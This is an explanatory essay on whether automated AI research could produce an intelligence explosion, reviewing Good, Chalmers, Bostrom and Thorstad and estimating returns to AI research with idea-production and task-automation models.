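People discussed self-improving machines long before they modeled them with growth equations. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, since that is an intellectual activity too. It would design better machines than people can, and those would design better ones still, leading to what he called an "intelligence explosion". His argument gives a reason to expect a feedback loop, but it does not establish how large each improvement would be. If each generation improved on the last by less and less, his premises would still hold, but there might be no explosion.

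Another version concerns speed instead of intelligence. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff set it out in 1985, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky summarized it in 1996. Suppose researchers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and the researchers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and computer speed reaches infinity within four years.

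In the idea production function, this calculation sets λ to 1 and β to 0, as Romer did. The chip data imply a β of about 0.2. With that value, each doubling takes 57% as long as the last instead of 50%, and the infinite point moves from 4 years to about 4.7. So an 18-fold decline in research productivity barely affects the speed argument. Other objections matter more. The estimate of β comes from transistor counts, not speed. It also relates progress to all research spending, including equipment, whereas here only the researchers would speed up and chip factories would take as long to build as before. Yudkowsky later abandoned the extrapolation from hardware trends. In 2013 he asked instead about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional cognitive ability a system gains by using the ability it already has to improve itself.

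In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into a formal argument. He identifies its most crucial assumption as a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is true, a machine that is 10% more intelligent than its designer can design one that is at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and a long enough series of these steps leads far beyond human intelligence.

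Chalmers saw that diminishing returns could break the series. He gives the example of a 10% increase that leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even continued forever, those gains add up to an improvement of only about 21%. This is much harsher than the diminishing returns in the idea production function, where progress may slow but never reaches a ceiling. He also considers that intelligence might have an upper limit, or that more intelligent systems might not be better designers. To allow for such limits, he notes that the thesis only has to hold for enough steps to reach superintelligence, perhaps a hundred.

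The r condition separates two claims that the proportionality thesis combines. The first is that a better system supplies proportionately more research, which is the assumption E = kA. The second is that this additional research is enough to make the next improvement as large as the last, even though it is harder to find. Whether the second claim holds depends on λ and β. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes both claims.

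### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that defenders of an intelligence explosion have not justified the growth they assume. One of his main reasons is falling research productivity. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. Besides the evidence on chips, he cites drug development, where the number of new drugs approved by US regulators per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s.

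Thorstad anticipates the reply that machines might escape diminishing returns. He grants that they can handle large bodies of knowledge better than people can, but argues that easy discoveries run out no matter who or what does the research. He writes that even a modest decline in research productivity would become very large when compounded over many cycles of self-improvement.

Thorstad is right that machine researchers would face diminishing returns, and the r condition assumes that they do. But the workforce would compound over the same cycles. At β = 0.5, research productivity falls 32-fold in ten doublings, yet progress still accelerates because research labour rises by more. Thorstad specifies in a footnote that his claim is about how much progress a fixed amount of research produces, whereas self-improvement increases the amount of research. To rule out acceleration, he would need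 to show that r is below 1, and a fall in research productivity shows only that β is above 0.

The same gap affects part of Thorstad's case against the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2014 Bostrom modelled the growth rate of machine intelligence as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that each further unit of intelligence takes. He argued from Moore's Law that recalcitrance might fall in proportion as systems improve. This argument assumed that a constant effort had kept computers doubling in capacity. Thorstad correctly objects that the effort spent on chips rose 18-fold. He then infers that hardware's recalcitrance has increased.

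That does not follow, because Bostrom's recalcitrance concerns absolute gains and the 18-fold rise concerns percentage growth. Each additional transistor now takes far less research effort than it once did. With a β of 0.2, the effort per additional transistor is proportional to A^−0.8, while Bostrom assumes A^−1. If design effort grew in line with transistor counts, Bostrom's model would still produce an explosion, though a slightly slower one. Thorstad's criticism therefore depends on his other argument, that intelligence does not grow in line with hardware.

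### What Thorstad can reply

Thorstad's best reply to the r condition is to challenge the assumption that research labour grows in proportion to the technology. From 1972 to 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved linearly at best.

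*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) changes the model so that the amount of research a fixed stock of computing power can do grows in proportion to A^η, where η (eta) need not be 1. Under full automation, progress then accelerates only if λη is greater than β. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, η must be above 0.5. If η were 0.25, each doubling would take 19% longer than the last, even though λ/β is 2. If research labour grew only with the logarithm of A, as would be suggested by performance rising linearly with the logarithm of computing power, progress would eventually slow down for any β above 0.

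For inference efficiency, however, the proportional link follows almost directly from arithmetic. Halving the computing power each researcher needs doubles the number that the same hardware can run, even if none becomes more intelligent. λ accounts for any losses from their working in parallel. Thorstad's reply therefore applies mainly to gains in ability, where the link between software quality and research output is unknown.

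The performance records are also weaker evidence than they look, because the shape of a trend depends on the scale. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of playing strength, so the same history of chess programs is a straight line in ratings and an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. Chalmers had similarly noted that an intelligence explosion on one scale could disappear on a logarithmic one. The model needs research output measured in units of human researchers, which neither chess ratings nor transistor counts provide.

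Thorstad could answer that adding equally able researchers is a poor substitute for having better ones, and his opponents partly agree. Chan and colleagues write that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. Tadepalli objects to the standard model because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could together outperform one of the field's leading researchers. If this is right, gains in efficiency alone would run into sharply diminishing returns. But gains in ability would be worth more than a head count suggests, which could make η larger than 1 for improvements of that kind. The objection can therefore lower or raise the chance of acceleration, depending on whether AI research mostly improves efficiency or ability.

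Thorstad can also argue that the burden of proof is on those who predict an intelligence explosion. He presents falling research productivity as one of five reasons for doubt, along with bottlenecks and physical limits, and does not claim that any of them makes an explosion impossible. An explosion requires rapid growth to continue while AI improves by several orders of magnitude, so a favourable r today is not enough. He makes this criticism of Chalmers, who supported the proportionality thesis by comparing what Alan Turing designed with what an average person could design. A single comparison from the earliest days of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, is weak evidence about returns many generations later.

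Thorstad uses world population as an example of how such extrapolations fail. Population grew at an accelerating rate for much of the 20th century, and a well-known model from 1960, which fit past growth reasonably well, projected that it would become infinite in 2026. But the conditions behind the acceleration did not last and growth slowed. The United Nations projections he cites have the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

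This reply is sound but limited. Past data on AI can provide estimates of r only for the range of progress that has already happened, and the model gives no reason to expect r to stay constant. But the reply does not justify confidence that progress would fade, because even a few doublings with r above 1 could be dramatic. *Rebooting the Singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025) answers the recent philosophical critics with evidence on progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur. Thorstad found this kind of support missing in Chalmers and Bostrom. The evidence and model shift the dispute from the general fact of diminishing returns to the value of r in AI research, where central estimates are somewhat above 1 but have wide margins of error.

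## How large are the measured returns to AI research?

An estimate of r for AI compares how fast AI software improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. If software efficiency doubled twice while research effort doubled once, r is 2. Both rates are hard to measure, and defensible choices about what to count can put the estimate above or below 1, the threshold above which fully automated research would speed up.

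### Fitting λ and β

Researchers usually measure the technology level, A, by training efficiency. They pick a level of performance, such as a certain score at recognising images, and track how much computing power developers needed each year to reach it. When the requirement halves, A has doubled. They measure research effort by counting people or publications.

With data on both research effort and progress over time, researchers can fit the idea production function by trying many values of λ and β and keeping those that reproduce the observed progress from the observed effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) surveyed methods for doing this in *Estimating Idea Production*, written for Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI. They warned that practical difficulties can make the results highly uncertain or unreliable.

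Most fields have no yearly data on software progress. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, also written for Epoch AI, had only an average growth rate for each field they studied, so they assumed that software improved at a constant pace. Under this assumption, they could estimate the ratio of λ to β but not their separate values. If research effort and software grow at steady rates g_E and g_A, then λ · g_E = β · g_A, so a λ of 1.4 with a β of 1 fits exactly as well as a λ of 0.7 with a β of 0.5. Estimating λ and β separately would require a record of how software progress responded when research effort suddenly jumped or stalled.

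Because data are scarce, Ho and Whitfill use Bayesian inference, a method that Erdil and colleagues describe. They start from a broad spread of values for λ and β, centred on steady exponential growth, and shift weight towards the values that fit the data. This gives 90% credible intervals, each of which has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the model and the starting spread are right. A single average can't shift the weight very far, so the intervals are wide and still depend partly on the starting spread.

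### The estimates, field by field

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects Epoch's early estimates and adds its own. The estimate it presents as most relevant is for computer vision, where the compute needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch's median estimate of r was 1.4, using the number of researchers in the field as the input.

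Forethought also estimates r from many families of algorithms, most of them unrelated to AI. Their median efficiency gain on large problems was 28% a year, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by roughly 7% a year between 1970 and 2014. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, which Forethought warns is especially uncertain. Its overall best guess for r in AI software is 1 to 4. If hardware stays fixed, it lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 as a matter of judgement, because past researchers had ever more compute for their experiments.

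Ho and Whitfill repeated the exercise for three fields, this time using the number of published papers as the input. For language models, they counted papers listed under both natural language processing and deep learning in a public research database. The table shows their results alongside Epoch's earlier ones. All intervals are 90% except the one for chess, which is a 95% interval that Tadepalli constructed from the published standard error.

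| Field | Central estimate of r | Interval | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, by researchers | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Forethought, from Epoch |
| Reinforcement learning, data efficiency | 1.6 | not given | Forethought, from Epoch |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | not given | Forethought, from Epoch |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | 3.5 | not given | Forethought, from Epoch |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Tadepalli, from Epoch |
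| Computer vision, by papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Reinforcement learning, by papers | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models, by papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |

Most central estimates are above 1, but most intervals extend below 1. The two results for computer vision agree closely, but they use much the same method on the same field, so neither independently confirms the other. Chess has the best data on output, because the ratings of chess programs track their performance over time, and it also has the lowest estimate. Forethought gives chess less weight because it is less like the systems that might automate research. That is fair, but the same objection applies to the solvers at the top of the range.

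Language models matter most, and theirs is the only interval in the table that lies entirely above 1. But that depends on using papers as the input. Ho and Whitfill also tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and compute after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It uses the steady-state formula with two inputs instead of one:

r = g_A / (ε · g_K + (1 − ε) · g_L)

Here g_K is the growth rate of compute, g_L is the growth rate of staff, and ε is the weight on compute. All growth rates here are continuous, so a quantity with a growth rate of 1.1 per year triples in a year.

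1. Compute spending grew at a rate of 1.3, or about 3.7-fold a year, and staff at 0.85, or about 2.3-fold.
2. In a competitive market, an input's weight should equal its share of spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which makes the share of compute 59%. Counting only research staff, and adding their equity and other research costs, raises it to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill use 67%.
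3. Research input therefore grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15.
4. Training efficiency for language models grew at about 1.1, so r is 1.1 divided by 1.15, or about 0.96.

The estimate of r depends much more on the choice of input than on the choice of weight. Across weights from 59% to 75%, r stays between 0.93 and 0.99. For the same technology, measuring input by papers instead of one company's staff and compute raises r from 0.96 to 1.89.

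### From r to a forecast

Chan and colleagues use the three estimates based on papers to work out how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. They first average the fitted exponents across the three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and so an r of about 1.39. The rest takes four steps:

1. The growth rate of software is proportional to A^(λ−β), which is A^0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies it by 2^0.39, or 1.31.
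2. Each doubling therefore takes 1/1.31, or 76%, as long as the one before.
3. For growth to become ten times faster, A has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, which is about 8.5. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine.
4. Training efficiency currently doubles about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, all nine take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) months, or about 17 months.

By then, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks, and software would be 512 times as efficient as at the start. The calculation assumes that r stays at 1.39 and that nothing else slows progress. It is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump in pace when automated researchers first start work. If the first doubling took one month instead of 4.5, the nine doublings would take less than four months.

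The next table repeats the calculation for other values of r from the estimates above, keeping λ at 1.40 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings | Pace of progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.89 (language models, by papers) | 63% | 12 months | 61 times the initial pace |
| 1.39 (average of three fields) | 76% | 17 months | 11 times |
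| 1.26 (computer vision, by papers) | 82% | 21 months | 6 times |
| 0.96 (language models, by OpenAI's inputs) | 104% | 48 months | 0.7 times |
| 0.83 (computer chess) | 122% | 102 months | 0.2 times |

At an r of 0.96, progress slows by about 30% over four years and never becomes ten times faster. After 17 months, software would be about 12 times as efficient instead of 512 times. That would still be rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but slightly slower than continuing at today's pace, which would make software about 14 times as efficient.

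The 17-month estimate also depends on λ itself. A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, even though researchers duplicate each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic, but hope the ratio r is still about right because the data constrain it better than the separate exponents. However, the 17 months depend on the difference between λ and β. If r is still 1.39, growth becomes ten times faster after about 23 months when λ is 1, and after about 44 months when λ is 0.5. So even a perfect measurement of r would leave the timing uncertain by a factor of two or three.

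Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates a chance of about 60% that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year. Tadepalli lists the paper's central value of r as 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

### Which way the errors run

The largest known error probably makes r look too high. Compute grew along with the research workforce over the period the estimates cover, and researchers used it to run more and larger experiments. Counting only people therefore attributes to them progress that the compute made possible. In the OpenAI figures, r is 1.1 divided by 0.85, or about 1.3, if staff is the only input, and 0.96 if compute is included.

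Automated research on fixed hardware would increase labour but not compute, so the estimates still need adjusting. In the simplest model with both inputs, labour has only a third of the total weight, so Ho and Whitfill divide all their estimates by three. The value for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and the others also fall below 1. Dividing by three assumes one particular answer to a separate dispute over how well extra researchers can make up for a lack of compute.

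The benefit of some improvements also depends on scale. The transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, makes large training runs much more efficient but has a fairly small effect on small ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) measured this by retraining older designs with and without individual innovations and extrapolating the results to the largest training runs. According to Tadepalli's summary, they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which scale-dependent changes contributed a factor of 2,700. That leaves a factor of only about 2.6 over eleven years, or roughly 9% a year, for improvements that help equally at any scale.

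Counting only those gains would put r at about 0.1, and automated research on fixed hardware would slow down almost immediately. That estimate is too pessimistic, because a company that stops buying chips still has its largest cluster, and its researchers can look for further improvements that work at that size. Still, the finding suggests that past progress came partly from moving to new scales where nobody had yet looked for improvements. Forethought makes the same point about low-hanging fruit. Fixed hardware would offer no new scales, so β could be higher than in the past.

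Leaving out post-training has the opposite effect. Post-training is what developers do to a model after its main training run, such as fine-tuning it on examples of good answers. Forethought groups it with better prompts and software that lets a model use tools. A single innovation in this group often improves results in a particular area as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase. Forethought thinks that including these gains, along with methods that make trained models run faster, could as much as double r.

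A factor of two would be a large correction. When gains multiply, their growth rates add, so r doubles only if the omitted improvements arrive as fast as the measured ones year after year. A few large one-time gains wouldn't be enough. Post-training researchers also belong in the research input, and if their number grew faster than that of other researchers, including them would cancel part of the increase in r.

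It is unclear whether errors in counting research effort make estimates of r too high or too low. A count of papers on language models leaves out ideas from neighbouring fields. For example, residual connections, which let information skip over layers of a neural network, came largely from work on computer vision and are now common in language models. Figures from one company leave out the university research that the company also uses. The direction of the error depends on whether the missing effort grew faster or slower than the counted effort. Ho and Whitfill think that university research probably grew more slowly than research at the AI companies. If so, including it would lower the measured growth of research effort and raise r. They also note that ideas from outside the large companies may be less useful, because they may fail at the scale of the largest models.

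Another weakness of counting papers is that many people who train models at companies don't publish. If the unpublished share of research has grown, the real input rose faster than the number of papers, and the true r is lower than 1.89. The true r would be higher than 1.89 if researchers now write more papers for the same amount of work.

Even the pace of software progress is uncertain. The rate of 1.1 that Ho and Whitfill use for language models means a doubling about every 7.6 months. Chan and colleagues use a more recent estimate of 4.5 months for the first step of their forecast. If the faster pace had held throughout the years the OpenAI data cover, r on that measure would be about 1.6 instead of 0.96. Progress may also have sped up partway through, when developers learned to train models that reason at length before they answer, and an average over the whole period would hide that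 change.

### More researchers or better ones

All the AI estimates in the first table measure how efficiently developers can match results that earlier systems had already achieved. Most measure training efficiency, although the number of automated researchers depends directly on inference efficiency. Chan and colleagues would like A to also cover gains in ability, but they concede that nobody knows how to weigh the two kinds of progress against each other.

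Forethought argues that new abilities have done more than lower costs to make AI useful, and that counting them might double r again. Ho and Whitfill are less sure that counting them would raise r. A somewhat smarter researcher may be worth many ordinary ones, which would raise r. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower r if software quality were measured by intelligence.

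Tadepalli estimates separate returns for efficiency and capability instead of combining them. In his model, AI research consists of many tasks. Efficiency is the amount of work a unit of compute does on the tasks AI can already perform, and capability is the share of tasks AI can perform. With compute and human staff fixed, software progress speeds up in the long run only if both returns are above 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still require humans limit the pace of research. Capability gains alone aren't enough either, because the same compute has to cover more tasks and the automated workforce doesn't grow.

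The return on efficiency is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. Tadepalli estimates efficiency growth at 0.92 a year, a weighted average of two sources. Half the weight is on the falling price of getting a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, excluding the part due to cheaper hardware. The other half is on three studies of training, including the scale-independent result of Gundlach and colleagues. Staff at the leading AI companies grew at about 0.86 a year, so the return is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

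This result is so close to 1 partly because of how he weights the studies. With prices alone it would be about 1.36, and with only the scale-independent gains it would again be about 0.1. The data also cover different periods, with prices running from April 2024 to November 2025 and staff figures starting in late 2022.

Nobody has a list of all the tasks in AI research, so Tadepalli estimates capability from their length. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the time horizon of each model, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half of the time. If a longer horizon means that AI can take over all tasks up to that length, the share it can perform depends on how working time divides between short and long tasks. The return on capability is then:

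r_C = k · s · g_h / ((1 − σ) · g_R)

The time horizon grows at a rate g_h of 1.93 a year, so it doubles every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth (the share s) to software and the rest to additional training compute. The exponent k describes how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer. At his value of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. In the denominator, g_R is the growth rate of research staff, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which he sets at 0.61. The result is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

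The higher number depends on a value of k estimated from only 15 tasks, all of which took people more than four hours. If Tadepalli includes every task longer than one hour, k falls to 0.52 and the return on capability falls to about 1.4, which is still above the return on efficiency. Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of 200,000 simulations that vary all the inputs.

Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli cautions that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs, and the model leaves out the compute that experiments need. The simulations are more useful for showing where better data would help. Learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both returns exceed 1, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. Both returns exceed 1 in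 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth, but in none of the fifth with the slowest.

He does not fully separate the two. If a model gets better at a task that AI could already perform, he counts this as a gain in efficiency, which treats a brilliant piece of work as equal to some number of adequate ones. That is reasonable for fixing a bug, but less so for choosing what to study, where many adequate choices may not add up to one excellent choice. Neither return would therefore properly measure an acceleration driven by AI systems with far better research judgement than any person.

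### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill doubt that further analysis of the same historical data will achieve much, and they propose experiments instead. One would measure how much software progress comes from better training data. Past studies inferred this from published models, which differ in many ways at once. Researchers could instead change the data and keep the algorithm fixed, or the reverse. If most progress came from data, Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely, although AI systems might learn to produce better data themselves.

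A second experiment would randomly assign different compute budgets to researchers and compare how many useful improvements each group finds. This would address the main weakness of the historical estimates, which is that labour and compute always grew together. r on fixed hardware would be close to the historical figure if the groups with small budgets found nearly as many improvements as the others, and far lower if they found very few.

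Ho and Whitfill also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs keep their advantage in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues came close to this in their retraining experiments and found that the size of the advantage often depends heavily on scale, but they had to extrapolate to the largest scales. A direct test would take as much compute as training a leading model, which only a few companies can afford.

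Those companies could also improve the estimates without running an experiment, by disclosing how they spend their research budgets. The weight given to compute in the OpenAI calculation comes from a single year's budget and some guesses about what that budget leaves out. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how they divide research spending between staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI systems that do research.

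## What happens if people must still do part of the research?

The value of r determines whether automated research would speed up, but only if machines can do every research task. People may go on choosing the questions, designing experiments or judging results long after machines do the rest. Better software then increases only the machine part of the workforce. How much this slows research depends on how much of the work people must still do and whether extra machine work can make up for the limited number of people.

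### The task model

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) apply a model of factory automation to research. They treat research as a large number of tasks that all contribute to new ideas. Machines do a share φ (phi) of the tasks, people do the rest, and φ can grow over time.

The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ (sigma), measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another. At σ = 0, the tasks combine in fixed proportions, so if a lab's staff can plan only ten experiments a week, robots that can run a thousand are no better than robots that can run ten. When σ is between 0 and 1, running more experiments partly makes up for less planning, but no number of experiments makes up for having no planning.

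If σ were above 1, no task would be essential. Aghion and colleagues set that case aside because accumulating machines would be enough for explosive growth, even without new automation. If σ is exactly 1, growth can explode before machines do every task. In one of their examples, growth explodes when machines do half the tasks in both production and research, provided diminishing returns are mild.

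With σ below 1, the human tasks put a ceiling on research output:

1. To find total research output, take the amount of work done on each task, raise it to the power (σ−1)/σ, average over all tasks, and raise the result to the power σ/(σ−1).
2. Before automation, L people spread their effort evenly over the tasks, and total output is L.
3. Now suppose machines do a share φ of the tasks in unlimited quantity at no cost. Because (σ−1)/σ is negative, these tasks drop out of the average.
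4. The L people move to the remaining tasks, so each of those gets 1/(1−φ) times as much human work as before.
5. Total output is then L · (1−φ)^(−1/(1−σ)).

The table shows how many times research output could rise.

| Share of tasks that machines do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 |

The column for σ = 0 matches Amdahl's law in computing, under which a program can run no faster than the part of it that must run in sequence. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this law to work with AI, treating the novel part of a job as the sequential part. It is a theoretical framework and does not measure how large the novel part is.

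Much of the gain comes from people moving to the remaining tasks. If they cannot move, perhaps because a lab's programmers do not know how to design experiments, the exponent shrinks to −σ/(1−σ). With 90% of tasks automated, every figure in the table falls to a tenth of its value. Output does not rise at σ = 0, and rises only 2.7-fold at σ = 0.3.

The share φ is measured by working time before automation, not by the number of activities. If machines take over nine of a researcher's ten activities but the tenth used to fill half the day, φ is 50%. Actual output would stay below the ceiling whenever machine work is limited, for example by scarce computing power.

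### Why partial automation gives a temporary boost

Suppose automation stops at 90% and σ is 0, so that effective research labour rises tenfold once. The growth rate, E^λ / A^β, jumps by a factor of 10^λ. The boost ends when A^β has also risen by an extra factor of 10^λ, so A has risen by an extra factor of 10^(λ/β), or 10^r.

For the US economy, where r is about one third, 10^r is 2.2. Growth of 1.5% a year takes about half a century to produce a gain of that size. A permanent tenfold increase in research labour would therefore eventually put technology about 50 years ahead of schedule, after which it would improve at its old pace. For language models, the same increase would produce a one-time gain of 9-fold under the estimate of r based on OpenAI's inputs, and 78-fold under the estimate based on published papers.

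These figures assume that the number of human researchers keeps growing as before. If that number stays constant, growth falls back to its old rate once technology is 10^r times better, and then keeps falling.

How long the boost lasts depends on how fast the human workforce was growing before. If λ is 1 and the workforce grows by 4.5% a year, growth starts at ten times its old rate and falls to twice the old rate after about 13 years. Staff at leading AI companies have grown about 2.3-fold a year, so a tenfold rise equals less than three years of hiring at that pace. If staff were the only input, growth would fall to twice its old rate after about eight months.

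If people must still do part of the research, a high r makes the one-time gain larger, but progress does not keep speeding up as it would under full automation. Once the supply of human work limits research, better software raises the maximum rate of progress only if it also lets machines take over more tasks.

### Steady automation in place of population growth

Aghion and colleagues show that a constant number of people can sustain constant growth if automation never stops. Suppose that each year machines take over a fixed fraction θ (theta) of the tasks that people still do. The automated share gets ever closer to 100% without reaching it. People concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so the ceiling on research output rises by θ/(1−σ) a year. If g_L is the growth rate of the human research workforce, technology grows in the long run at:

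g_A = r · (θ/(1−σ) + g_L)

This is the steady-state formula with a second source of research labour. To keep the US economy growing at 1.5% a year with a constant research workforce and σ at 0.3, machines would have to take over about 3.2% of the remaining research tasks every year, which would halve the human share every 22 years. The formula holds only if the supply of machine work grows faster than the ceiling, so that people remain the scarce part.

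Progress can accelerate even without full automation if technological progress itself speeds up the automation of tasks. Tadepalli bases his two conditions for AI research on this possibility. If λ and β are both 1 and σ is 0.5, growth speeds up only if research labour more than doubles each time the technology level doubles. The ceiling that human tasks place on research labour rises that fast if machines take over more than 29% of the remaining human tasks per doubling. People would always have some tasks left, but these would make up a shrinking share of the work. Tadepalli's other condition, on efficiency, must also hold.

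A human step can also hold back research by making it less profitable. Aghion and colleagues model inventions that replace earlier ones and need two steps, the first done by machines and the second by people. As machines speed up the first step, each invention earns money for a shorter time before the next one replaces it, so companies have less reason to pay people for the second step. In the extreme case where inventions follow one another instantly, the return on human research falls to zero and innovation tapers off. This effect depends on inventors losing their income when a rival overtakes them, so it applies less to publicly funded research or to a company that replaces its own products.

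### Weak links in the US economy

Economists call tasks of this kind weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate how much weak links have mattered in the United States since 1950 and use the results to project future growth.

In one model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines when those become cheaper. At the moment of the switch the two cost the same, so the switch itself doesn't raise productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because machines keep improving faster than people do.

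Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Studies of how easily machines replace labour in the whole economy mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. These estimates also reflect firms changing which tasks they automate, so σ should be lower. The share of business output that goes to owners of computers also suggests a low σ. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power has multiplied. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have kept growing.

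To measure automation, Jones and Tonetti had a language model list 100 or more essential tasks for each industry and rate how far firms had automated each one in different years. In the private business sector, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. Combining these estimates with official data, they find that machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950 but machines had improved just as fast, the sector would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity.

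The method is fragile. If the true pace of automation was half the language model's estimate, the lower bound on the machines' lead falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The 87% becomes 57% if σ is 0.1 and 134% if σ is 0.5. The 134% figure would mean that productivity would have fallen without further automation. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary, and Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, put automation's share of past growth at around half. The general point doesn't depend on the exact figures. Aghion and colleagues had already noted that computers became about a hundred billion times faster after the Second World War, yet economic growth did not accelerate.

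In Jones and Tonetti's projections, automation speeds up research, which improves machines and leads to more automation. They set λ to 1 and β to 3 and consider two cases. In the first, machines keep improving as they have in the private business sector. Economic growth rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.

In the second case, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their annual rate of improvement was 9.5 percentage points higher than people's. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite in the model before 2060 unless people must always do some of the tasks. If they must always do 3%, growth eventually drops to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve.

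In the first case, it makes almost no difference for 75 years whether machines will eventually do every task or only 97% of them. The tasks people still do already hold back growth, and the economy takes that long to get near the point where the last 3% matter.

A simple formula explains most of the difference between the two cases. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback as:

(people's yearly improvement + x/(1−σ)) / growth of output

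Here x is the fraction of remaining tasks that machines take over each year. Growth explodes if the result is above 1. If x is 1.7% and output grows by 3%, the result is about 1. If x is 4%, it is about 2. The first case is close to the threshold, so its long-run path is very sensitive to σ. Raising σ to 0.5 in that case, with the other figures unchanged, would increase the result to 1.3.

The projections are a poor guide to AI research. Jones and Tonetti use a single automation process for both production and research, so in their model research cannot be fully automated before the rest of the economy. Their examples of tasks that may stay human for decades include calming a patient with dementia, rewiring a building and running a kindergarten class. Such tasks would limit how much AI raises national income, but AI companies do not need them to write better software. AI research could therefore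 speed up for years with only a modest effect on economic growth. In the same model, even infinite productivity in all the work that software now does would raise US output by only about 2% at a σ of 0.5.

### Could the last tasks fall quickly?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes weak links. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor replies to Jones and Tonetti that growth will reach at least 30% by 2040 because automation will come earlier than they allow. He quotes 13% as their fastest scenario for that year, but the March 2026 version of their paper has just under 10%. Both sides in this part of the dispute accept the mathematics of weak links but disagree about how fast the human tasks will disappear.

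Machines may eventually take over the last human tasks because data from one task can help them learn others. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines eventually take over every task if such links connect them all, even if some tasks are much harder to learn from data than others. But this result holds only in the limit, with no date for full automation, so human tasks could still slow research for a long time.

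Full automation may also be unnecessary for explosive growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model of several linked research fields in which such growth is possible despite bottlenecks, as long as automation advances fast enough. This agrees with Tadepalli's result for AI research alone.

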